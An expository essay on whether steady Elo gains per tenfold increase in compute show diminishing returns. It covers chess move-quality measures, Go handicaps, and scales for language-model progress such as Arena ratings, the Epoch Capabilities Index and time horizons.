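Researchers can grade a player's moves one at a time without knowing who won. If skill measured this way also rose steadily with each tenfold increase in compute, the straight Elo lines would be harder to attribute to the rating system. Few researchers have plotted move quality against compute, but many have plotted it against Elo, mostly for human chess players. A measure of move quality that is linear in Elo is also linear in log compute wherever Elo is, as long as programs and people with the same rating make similar mistakes.

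### Average loss per move

Chess engines evaluate positions in pawns. If the best move keeps a player 0.40 pawns ahead and the player's actual move leaves a lead of 0.10, the loss is 0.30. The average loss per move, taken over hundreds of moves, is lower for better players. The measure assumes that the engine is right and that a tenth of a pawn matters equally in every position.

The second assumption doesn't hold for people. Regan found in *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016) that players rated around 2600 lose about 0.06 pawns per move in level positions but 0.12 when they are 0.75 pawns ahead. He therefore scales errors down in lopsided positions. In the version described by Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, an advantage of x pawns counts as ln(1 + x), and a disadvantage counts as the same amount below zero:

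| Evaluation before and after the move | Raw loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|
| Level, then 1 pawn behind | 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 pawns ahead, then 1 ahead | 1 | 0.41 |
| 2 pawns behind, then 3 behind | 1 | 0.29 |
| Level, then 5 pawns behind | 5 | 1.79 |

Regan and Haworth chose this formula because it made the average error about equal in level and lopsided positions, across many kinds of event. The formula could also produce a straight line against Elo, though they didn't choose it for that purpose.

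### A rating from moves alone

Average loss takes no account of how tempting the other moves were. Regan and Haworth built a model that does, with two numbers for each player. Sensitivity, s, is the size of error the player can notice, so a lower s means a better player. Consistency, c, reflects how reliably the player avoids moves that are clearly worse. A move with a scaled loss of d gets a weight

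y = exp(−(d/s)^c)

and the player chooses it with probability

p = p₁^(1/y)

where p₁ is the probability of choosing the best move, set so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

Take a position with only three legal moves, where the second-best loses 0.1 pawns and the third loses 0.5, both after scaling. With the values that Regan and Haworth fitted to players rated 1600 and 2700, the model predicts:

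| | Best move | Loses 0.1 | Loses 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player rated 1600 | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| Player rated 2700 | 68% | 31% | 0.7% |

The two players choose the small error about equally often, but the weaker one chooses the large error eleven times as often.

To estimate s and c, Regan and Haworth searched for the values that best reproduced how often players chose the engine's first move, second move and so on. These are some of the results for games from 2006 to 2009:

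| Elo | Chose the engine's first move | Scaled loss per move | s | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.137 | 0.168 | 0.436 |
| 2000 | 46.1% | 0.115 | 0.143 | 0.464 |
| 2400 | 51.8% | 0.074 | 0.100 | 0.492 |
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.056 | 0.080 | 0.513 |

The last step turns s and c into an "intrinsic" rating. Regan and Biswas explain in *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play* that this conversion is fitted to the Elo ratings of the players in the training data. An intrinsic rating of 2400 therefore means that someone's moves resemble those of players rated 2400. If the official list is stretched at the bottom, the intrinsic ratings will be too, so they can't show whether equal Elo gaps are equal amounts of skill. The match rate (how often players choose the engine's first move) and average loss are better evidence because they don't use Elo.

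Intrinsic ratings can still disagree with ratings based on results. Sonas compares players with their rivals, and his historical ratings put the nineteenth-century champions Paul Morphy and Wilhelm Steinitz well above 2700. Regan compares their moves with an engine's and rates both below 2500, as he notes in *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023).

### Where the relation is straight and where it bends

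Between 1600 and 2700, the match rate and scaled loss both follow a nearly straight line against Elo. Below 1600, in games from the Chess Olympiads of 2010 to 2018, the match rate clearly curved, while scaled loss stayed straight to below 1400. In the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 2+* notes, Regan warns that the straight line for scaled loss "could be an artifact of the formula used for the scaling."

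He also reports that unscaled loss, with each blunder capped at 4 pawns, produced a very similar graph, so the logarithm can't be the whole reason the graph is straight.

The bend in the match rate could have come from FIDE's rating list, which was too spread out below 2000 until the correction of March 2024. For games from 2010 to 2019, Regan's notes for the University at Buffalo report how well a straight line fits each measure with and without that correction, using R², the share of the variation that the line explains:

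| Measure | Original ratings | Corrected ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Played one of the engine's top three moves | 0.979 | 0.986 |
| Scaled loss | 0.986 | 0.958 |
| Unscaled loss | 0.976 | 0.937 |

The correction also brought the match rate closer to a straight line, with an R² of 0.991. This supports the corrected scale, because Sonas derived it from game results without looking at moves. But the same correction made both measures of loss less linear.

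No adjustment to the ratings could make both the match rate and average loss form straight lines against Elo, because they would then form a straight line against each other, and over the full range they don't. Most of the mismatch comes from the weakest players. Without the eight lowest rating groups, scaled loss fits a line well with either set of ratings (0.992 and 0.986).

Newer games haven't settled the matter. From July to December 2024, the match rate followed a straight line against rating, while scaled loss followed a curve. In January 2025 both were straight, and Regan concluded that both should be strictly linear across all human levels. He then used linearity to test whether FIDE's ratings had recovered. This is a reasonable way to monitor a rating list, but it can't show that accurate ratings produce straight lines, because the test assumes they do.

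### Lines that reach perfection at different ratings

A good fit over the human range says little about what happens beyond it. Regan's 2016 data covered 2.9 million positions at 36 rating levels. Unscaled loss fitted a line with an R² above 0.99, and scaled loss did slightly better. Yet the two lines reached zero loss about 200 points apart, and other measures disagree by much more:

| Measure | Rating at which the line reaches perfection |
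|---|---|
| Unscaled loss (2016) | 3200 |
| Scaled loss (2016) | 3400 |
| Top three moves, losing at most half a pawn (2023) | 3900 |
| Top three moves (2023) | 4000 |
| Engine's first move (2023) | 5400 |

The first figure for a perfect player is lower than the published ratings of the engines that Regan used as judges. The last figure is too high because a perfect player wouldn't match any one engine every time. Strong engines agree with each other on the best move only about 75 to 80 percent of the time.

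An engine used as a judge also can't recognize play much better than its own. If a player finds a move that is better than the engine's choice but the engine undervalues it, the analysis counts the move as an error. In the University at Buffalo notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), Regan estimates that the analysis behind his recent graphs is reliable up to about 3100 Elo. Today's strongest programs are rated well above that.

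Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* calculates intrinsic ratings for chess programs from 1978 to 2015. They rise from 2120 for Chess 4.7 in 1978 to 2850 for Deep Blue in 1997 and 3160 for Hydra in 2005, then stay near 3000. The rise confirms that programs were choosing better moves. But the ratings level off just where Rybka 3, the engine used to judge the moves, stops being reliable, which limits what the later ratings can show. The margins of error are also large, at 490 points for Chess 4.7 and 190 for Deep Blue, and the ratings are arranged by year, not by compute.

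Some evidence on thinking time comes from human games. Regan estimates that players in weekly blitz tournaments on Chess.com choose moves more than 600 points worse than in slow games. Individual results vary too much to give a curve. In the 2016 world championship, Magnus Carlsen's intrinsic rating was 2835 in both the slow games and the faster tiebreak, while Sergey Karjakin's fell from 2890 to 2315, according to *Magnus and the Turkey Grinder* (2016). The tiebreak had only four games, and Carlsen's rating for it has a margin of error of 250 points.

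### Changing the judge

In 2006, Guid and Bratko used the program Crafty to rank fourteen world champions by average loss in their title matches. José Raúl Capablanca came first. Critics objected that Crafty, rated no higher than 2620, was weaker than the champions being ranked. Guid and Bratko later tested how much the choice of engine matters.

In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko repeated the analysis at depths from 2 to 12 plies, and then with three stronger programs. At every depth and with every program, Capablanca remained ahead of a control group of other champions, and after them came Max Euwe and then Steinitz. Champions with similar scores could change places. For example, Crafty ranked Anatoly Karpov above Garry Kasparov at all depths, but Rybka 3 ranked Kasparov higher.

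The losses changed much more than the order. At shallow depths, average loss fell as the engine searched deeper and chose better moves. At greater depths it could rise again, because an engine's evaluation of a winning position tends to grow with deeper search, so the same mistake counts as a larger loss. Different programs also gave very different average losses for the same moves.

A weak engine can therefore correctly rank players who are clearly different in skill, but the measured gaps between them depend on the engine and its settings. A graph of average loss against log compute could be straight with one engine and curved with another.

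Average loss also depends on the positions a player reaches. Guid and Bratko note that Capablanca preferred simple positions, where errors are easier to avoid. Programs with more compute may steer games toward different kinds of position, so a fair comparison would have every program choose moves in the same positions.

### Counting errors against perfect play

Endgame tables list the result with perfect play for every chess position with only a few pieces left. A move is an error if it turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The error rate therefore has a natural zero that doesn't depend on an engine's fallible evaluations.

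Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, applied this test to positions with at most six pieces. They had 24.6 million decisions from amateurs playing three-minute games online and 880,000 from top tournament players. They left out lost positions, where no move can make the result worse. The difficulty of the position predicted errors much better than the player's rating or the time remaining. For example, where only one move preserved the result, players erred more often when there were more wrong moves. An error rate therefore depends on the test positions as much as on the player.

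The measure also misses some kinds of skill. If two moves both keep a draw, neither counts as an error, even if one is much harder for the opponent to answer and so wins more games.

A simple model connects error rates to Elo by assuming that the first player to make an error loses, much as the first team to score won in the earlier example. A's odds of winning are then B's error rate divided by A's, so cutting A's error rate to a tenth adds 400 Elo points. If Elo rises in a straight line by 220 points per tenfold increase in compute, as in Connect Four, the model implies that each tenfold increase divides the error rate by about 3.5. A log-linear Elo curve therefore corresponds, in this model, to a power law between error rate and compute.

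Human chess doesn't work this way if average loss is used as the error rate. Between ratings of 1600 and 2700, scaled loss falls by a factor of only 2.4, while the Elo formula gives the stronger player odds of about 560 to 1. Most of the loss comes from small inaccuracies that don't decide the game on their own. A modest advantage per move can make victory nearly certain over a game, and large blunders become rare much faster than the average loss falls.

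A measure of skill with a natural zero can still be expressed in different units. If the error rate falls from 8 percent to 4, 2 and 1 over successive tenfold increases in compute, the improvement is steady on a logarithmic scale but shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2 and then 1 on a linear one. People who care about the number of errors and people who care about the odds of winning could reasonably choose different scales.

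Studies of programs haven't yet shown which shape is typical. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) compared the open-source program Leela Chess Zero with tables for three- and four-piece endgames. It tested an intermediate and a strong version, each with search and with the neural network alone. Comparing two versions can show whether training reduces errors, but not the shape of the trend, because a straight line fits any two points. According to 2024 slides from the University of Alberta, where the three work, nobody can measure a program's distance from perfect play in the openings and middlegames of chess or Go, because perfect play there is unknown.

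Connect Four has a solver for the whole game. When Neumann and Gros compared networks of different sizes with it, as described earlier, the larger networks did better, but the improvement did not follow a power law.

### What a handicap stone is worth

Handicaps measure the difference in skill between two players by the head start the weaker one needs to make the match even. In Go, a difference of one rank is supposed to equal one handicap stone. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu, for beginners, up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan.

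The European Go Federation gives each rank 100 points on its own scale, but it doesn't treat those points as Elo points. In the formula it adopted in 2021, the odds in an even game between players rated A and B are

odds = ((3300 − B) / (3300 − A))^7

This makes one rank worth far more Elo among strong players:

| Players in an even game | Stronger player's expected score | Elo value of one rank |
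|---|---|---|
| 19 kyu against 20 kyu | 56% | 39 |
| 10 kyu against 11 kyu | 58% | 54 |
| 1 dan against 1 kyu | 64% | 97 |
| 7 dan against 6 dan | 75% | 187 |

The federation's previous formula gave different values, but they also rose with skill, from about 87 Elo points per stone for beginners to 248 for the strongest amateurs. A one-stone difference therefore corresponds to more Elo points among stronger players.

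A compute curve that is straight in Elo would flatten if it were plotted in handicap stones. Thompson, Ge and Manso found that Go programs gained 246 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power. By the current formula, that gain equals about 4.2 ranks for an 11 kyu player, 2.4 for a 1 kyu player and 1.3 for a 6 dan player.

The conversion assumes that adjacent ranks are one stone apart at every level. Even games alone can't test this, but handicap games can, because the weaker player should win half of them if the handicap is right.

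Chess players can give a head start in material, such as a pawn, and its value also grows with skill. Regan compared Stockfish's evaluations with the points players went on to score in games between evenly matched opponents. In both groups he studied, the scores closely followed a logistic curve, but the curve was about 60 percent steeper for players rated in the 2600s than for those in the 1600s. If a one-pawn advantage gave the weaker group a 60 percent score, equivalent to a 70-point Elo lead, it would give the stronger group about 66 percent, equivalent to 113 points. These advantages arose during play, so starting a pawn up might be worth a different amount.

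A handicap in stones or pawns measures how large an advantage a player can overcome, while Elo measures how reliably the player wins. A stone or a pawn is the same physical advantage at every level, but stronger players make better use of it, so it isn't clearly a more objective unit than an Elo point.

Time odds are harder to use when the other axis is compute. If a program's skill is defined as the thinking time that an identical copy needs to match it, doubling its time always adds one doubling of skill, so the line is straight by definition. Measuring training in units of search, as Jones did in Hex, avoids this circularity and doesn't depend on the spacing of Elo points. However, if the curves for training and search bend in the same way, this measure won't show it.

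### Joining move quality to compute

In chess, Thompson, Ge and Manso measured a gain of 242 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing power. The players in Regan and Haworth's study span 1,100 points, which is equivalent to about 4.5 such increases. If programs made the same errors as people with the same ratings, their scaled loss would fall by about 0.018 pawns with each tenfold increase. If it kept falling at that rate from the 2700 level, it would reach zero after roughly three more increases.

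Move quality therefore agrees with a straight Elo line over most of the human range, but average loss can't keep falling at that rate for long. The agreement is also indirect, because it combines moves played by people with a compute curve measured on programs. A direct test would need one family of programs, trained at many levels of compute, to choose moves in a fixed set of positions with known results. Solved games and small endgames already provide such positions. The experimenters would still have to decide whether to plot errors, the logarithm of errors, or the head start needed for an even match, and at most one of those graphs is likely to be straight.

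## Whether the curves show diminishing returns

An input has diminishing returns if each added unit of it yields less than the one before. People often read a straight line of Elo against log compute as evidence that compute works this way. The argument has three steps:

1. Each tenfold increase in compute raises a program's rating by the same number of points.
2. Equal rating gains are equal gains in skill.
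3. Therefore, each added unit of compute buys less skill than the one before.

Researchers have measured a steady rise in ratings with each tenfold increase in compute, and the pattern holds fairly well for training compute in Hex, Connect Four and Pentago. Each tenfold increase takes ten times as much added compute as the one before, so returns diminish if equal rating gains are equal gains in skill. But no experiment has shown that they are. Equal rating gains multiply the odds of winning by equal factors, and treating such a factor as an amount of skill requires a further assumption.

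One could just as well assume that equal gains in playing strength are equal gains in skill. Whether returns diminish would then depend on the game's scaling exponent. With an exponent of 1, each unit of compute would add the same amount of strength. In Hex, the exponent is about 1.3, so ten times the compute gives about 20 times the strength and returns increase. In Connect Four, the exponent is 0.55, so ten times the compute gives only about 3.5 times the strength and returns diminish.

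On the Elo scale, any rising straight line against log compute shows diminishing returns, however steep it is. This is true whether a program scores 99 percent or 51 percent against a copy with half its compute. Since every slope leads to the same conclusion, the conclusion comes from the scale.

### One set of results on three scales

In a made-up example, a program with an exponent of 1 plays an opponent that never changes. They start with equal compute, and the program's compute then doubles four times.

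| Program's compute | Winning odds | Elo lead | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 120 | 67% |
| 4 | 4 to 1 | 241 | 80% |
| 8 | 8 to 1 | 361 | 89% |
| 16 | 16 to 1 | 482 | 94% |

The odds are proportional to compute, so each added unit raises them by the same amount. The Elo lead grows by 120 points per doubling, so the first added unit adds 120 points and the last eight add about 15 each on average. The win rate rises 17 percentage points with the first doubling and only 5 with the last, so it appears to level off. All three columns describe the same games, and any two can be calculated from the third.

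A different opponent changes the shape of the win-rate curve again. If the opponent has 16 times the program's starting compute, the program's win rate rises from 6 percent to 11, 20, 33 and 50 over the same four doublings, so each doubling adds more than the one before.

Playing strength is the best candidate for a natural scale for games. Lewis (2026) explains in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that strength has a true zero, at which a player loses to everybody, and that doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of beating any opponent. Elo ratings have no true zero.

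But the strength scale depends on what counts as a contest. Suppose two Connect Four programs play until one is two wins ahead. This squares the odds, as in the shoot-out described earlier, so the exponent rises from 0.55 to 1.1 if we ignore draws. Compute would then have diminishing returns in single games and increasing returns in matches, even though the programs play the same moves.

### What doesn't depend on the scale

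Changing the skill scale while keeping programs in the same order can give a rising curve almost any shape. For example, if more compute always makes a program better, we could use each program's compute as its skill score, and a graph of skill against compute would be straight by definition. Squaring the scores would bend the line up, and taking their square roots would bend it down.

Other statements stay true on any such scale:

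| Statement | Depends on the scale? |
|---|---|
| Program A is better than program B | No |
| Beyond a certain size, larger networks play no better | No |
| A program with twice the compute scores 67 percent | No |
| At the same level of play, one training method improves twice as fast as another | No, if the change of scale is smooth |
| The curve is straight, or bends up or down | Yes |
| The last doubling added less skill than the one before | Yes |

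Connect Four programs level off at perfect play on every scale, because programs that play equally well get equal scores. The drop among the largest Oware networks also appears on every scale, because changing the scale doesn't change how the networks rank. But a limit that programs approach without reaching can disappear on another scale. In the example, the win rate never reaches 100 percent, but the odds of winning grow without limit.

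Speeds of improvement can be meaningfully compared only at the same level of play. Suppose two training methods both bring programs to a rating of 1500, where one gains 100 points per doubling of compute and the other gains 50. A smooth change of scale stretches or shrinks both gains by the same factor. But it may stretch gains at 1500 and shrink gains at 2500, or the reverse, so a comparison between those levels depends on the scale.

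In chess, doubling a player's thinking time improves their score by less as games get longer. This result doesn't depend on the unit of skill. But to conclude that each doubling adds less skill, we must again assume that equal scores reflect equal differences in skill.

### Gaps that close and gaps that last

The choice of unit also affects whether developers with little compute seem to catch up with those who have more. Fogelson and colleagues consider any measure of performance P that changes smoothly with compute and never falls as compute rises. Two developers start with the same compute, C₀. One developer's compute grows by a factor of b each year, and the other's by a smaller factor, a, which is still above 1. The measure is "meek" if the gap

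P(bᵗ · C₀) − P(aᵗ · C₀)

shrinks to zero as the number of years t increases, for every choice of a, b and C₀. The name comes from the saying that the meek shall inherit the earth. All other measures are "mighty", and on these a gap can last, though it doesn't have to grow.

Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers' results rise toward the same value. On a measure without a limit, the gap between them closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The logarithm of bᵗ · C₀ is t · log(b) plus a constant, so after many years the ratio between the two developers' log compute settles at log(b)/log(a). Taking the logarithm again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference. The proof also assumes that the gain per unit of log log compute eventually only rises or only falls. A log-linear Elo curve grows much faster than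 log log compute, so it is mighty.

Fogelson and colleagues also prove that the same measures are meek if the developers' compute grows as two different powers of time instead of exponentially.

The figures they use for AI imply that effective compute, which counts improvements in algorithms as well as hardware, grows about 11-fold a year for leading developers and about fourfold for developers who spend the same amount every year. The next table uses the round figures from the earlier example, tenfold and threefold. In it, both developers' programs have an exponent of 1 and start equal in strength to a fixed opponent.

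| Year | Win rates against the fixed opponent | Gap in win rate | Elo gap | Leader's score in a direct match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% and 75% | 16 points | 209 | 77% |
| 2 | 99% and 90% | 9 points | 418 | 92% |
| 3 | 99.9% and 96.4% | 3.5 points | 627 | 97% |
| 4 | 99.99% and 98.8% | 1.2 points | 837 | 99% |

A player can keep getting stronger after its win rate against a fixed opponent has almost stopped rising. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with chess, where a cheap smartphone can now defeat a world champion. A much larger computer would easily beat the phone, but its win rate against people would be hardly any higher.

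The theorems don't show how long a gap will take to close. On a meek measure the gap first widens, as it does here in the first year, and it may take decades to shrink. The theorems also classify measures rather than abilities. Converting a win rate into odds, which takes one line of algebra, turns a meek measure into a mighty one.

### Choosing the scale by its purpose

One reply is that the scale isn't arbitrary for someone who knows what the compute is for. Fogelson and colleagues recommend choosing a measure based on that purpose. They compare two software engineers who use AI to write code. One wants fewer errors on tasks of a few hours, which is a measure with a ceiling, while the other wants the AI to take on the longest tasks it can, which has no ceiling.

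If the goal is to beat one opponent who never improves, for a fixed payment per win, the win rate is the right measure and returns diminish quickly. In the first example, going from 15 units of compute to 16 adds only 0.4 percentage points. If the payment is instead for winning ten games in a row against the same opponent, the chance of earning it with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units of compute is 0.1, 1.7, 11, 31 and 55 percent. Each of these doublings adds more than the one before.

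In a contest among rivals, a developer's results also depend on the others' compute. If all of them double their compute, their results against one another stay the same, although each new program would beat its predecessor two times in three. A developer who stops buying compute falls behind, as the direct matches in the last table show. Fogelson and colleagues say their definitions don't cover such contests, because the outcome depends on several players' abilities at once. Their example is a government contract that goes to the best model. The leader gets the whole contract however small its lead, even on a measure where the gap is closing.

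A task with a fixed pass mark gives a third shape. Extra compute adds no value until it lets the program pass, and none after that. Fogelson and colleagues think some dangerous abilities may work like this, such as reliably helping a user reproduce a software vulnerability. For these abilities, the time when cheaper models reach the mark is important, but how far a leading model exceeds it may matter little.

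In each case, the purpose determines the shape of the returns. But these are returns in money, contracts or passes, and they differ between purposes even when the program is the same. A buyer can use them to decide whether more compute is worth the price, but they can't show that skill itself has diminishing returns.

### Votes on language models

Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, ranks language models using the Bradley-Terry model, with an extension that adjusts for the style of the answers, according to its *FAQ*. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) converts such ratings to the Elo scale in the same way as for games, so a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 that a voter prefers the higher-rated model. If the best rating rose by 100 points a year, it would form a straight line over time, while the corresponding Bradley-Terry strength would grow exponentially,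 by about 78 percent a year. The votes alone couldn't show whether progress was really linear or exponential.

Chatbot Arena also has draws. Its online method treats a tie as a win and a loss at once, which pulls the two models' ratings together (*Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, 2025). But ties seem to do little to the shape of the scale. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) fits ratings to about 1.8 million votes, counting ties and votes of "both are bad" as half a win for each side. These ratings have a correlation of 0.999 with ratings fitted only to votes with a winner. The gaps between ratings could still be much larger in one set than in the other, but with a correlation that high, ties can bend the scale only a little.

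The same paper argues that people's standards have been rising. Rising standards should affect judgments of whether an answer is good more than votes on which of two answers is better, because a voter holds both answers to the same standard.

Ratings still depend on the pool of models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) warns against subtracting ratings from different arenas, because each arena's ratings are fitted separately. Large rating gaps need the same caution here as in games, since Tang and colleagues rejected the Bradley-Terry model for Chatbot Arena's votes too.

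The ceiling at perfect play is less likely to carry over, because most questions people ask have no known perfect answer. But if voters could no longer tell two excellent answers apart, the ratings would level off in much the same way, even if the models kept improving.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. A model with capability C gets this expected score on a benchmark (a standard test) of difficulty D:

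score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Apart from the units, this is the Elo formula with a benchmark in place of the opponent. The extra number α, which describes how sharply a benchmark separates models, varies by benchmark, so the same gain on the index multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a different factor on each one. An Elo gain multiplies a player's odds by the same factor against every opponent, and Lewis points out that the index lacks this simple meaning.

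Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without using any information about compute. They then fitted a straight line to capability against log training compute in each of three families of Llama models. On average, capability rose by 0.39 units per tenfold increase in compute. On a benchmark with α equal to 1, that would raise a score of 50 percent to about 60 percent.

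This is weaker evidence for a straight line than the board game experiments. Each family had only four models, and the steepest slope was about 1.7 times the shallowest. Ho and colleagues expected a straight line when they fitted one, and acknowledge the true relationship might have another shape.

The index can also be converted into another unit, the time horizon. The evaluation group METR defines this as the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that a model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues found that

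time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

Combined with the average slope for the Llama models, this implies that the time horizon grows as compute to the power of 0.62. Ten times the compute would let a model handle tasks about four times as long. The same improvement therefore appears as a straight line on the index, a power law in task length, and a curve that levels off on any single benchmark.

The size of the steps on the index depends on the logistic curve, and the data give little reason to prefer that curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, which explained 86.8 percent of the variation in scores, against 86.4 percent for the logistic curve. Going from 80 to 90 percent takes the same gain in capability as going from 50 to 60 if the line is straight, but twice as much if the curve is logistic.

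Lewis found a correlation of about 0.97 between models' scores on the index and their rank order, so a moderately different curve would probably produce a similar broad trend. But that also means the gaps between models' scores add little information beyond their order.

### Equal steps in capability

Epoch AI's documentation describes its index as linear, and the argument for diminishing returns rests on the same assumption about Elo. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on the index is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, though Epoch notes that other things people care about may not be linear in these units. When the index was launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. According to Globaia, which uses Epoch's data, the best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174. If the relation had held throughout, that 52-point rise would mean a time horizon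 more than a thousand times as long.

People's impressions don't clearly support equal steps. In an analysis that included older models, Ho and colleagues estimated a step of about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 1 unit from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although many people found the second step less impressive. They suggest that people had got used to the models released in between, or that the data on older models were too sparse. Lewis replies that the size of these steps comes from the statistical model's assumptions, so we shouldn't expect it to match people's impressions.

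Treating the time horizon as the true scale gives stranger results. Lewis notes that it rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that single update was a larger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. By Epoch's rule of 5 points per doubling, it was a gain of only about 6 or 7 points.

The unit also determines what counts as acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether four measures of progress had sped up, one of which was the logarithm of the time horizon. On that measure, a time horizon that doubled every six months would count as steady progress, though it would be accelerating if measured in minutes. Three of the four measures sped up, apparently with the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering.

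Curvature depends on the scale, but a smooth change of unit can't create a sudden bend like this. Lewis offers another explanation, which he calls far from conclusive. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many test the kind of reasoning that newer models are trained for. The bend could therefore come from joining old and new benchmarks. Historical chess ratings have a similar problem, because a switch between rating lists can look like a change in the rate of progress.

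The choice of benchmarks has effects similar to the choice of opponents. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, much as near-copies of a chess program can change the rating gaps between other programs. A single number also hides specialization. For example, several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images.

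Lizka (2026) argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that slopes and trends in benchmark scores mean little unless the scores have natural units. Elo ratings in games have a natural unit, the odds of winning, though it doesn't settle how much skill a given gain represents. Benchmarks have a further problem, which Lewis illustrates with programming. If one model beats another on a coding test 99.9 percent of the time, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, but that doesn't mean it is 1,000 times better at writing software. In chess, winning is most of what people mean by playing well, while a coding test covers only a sample of programmers' work.
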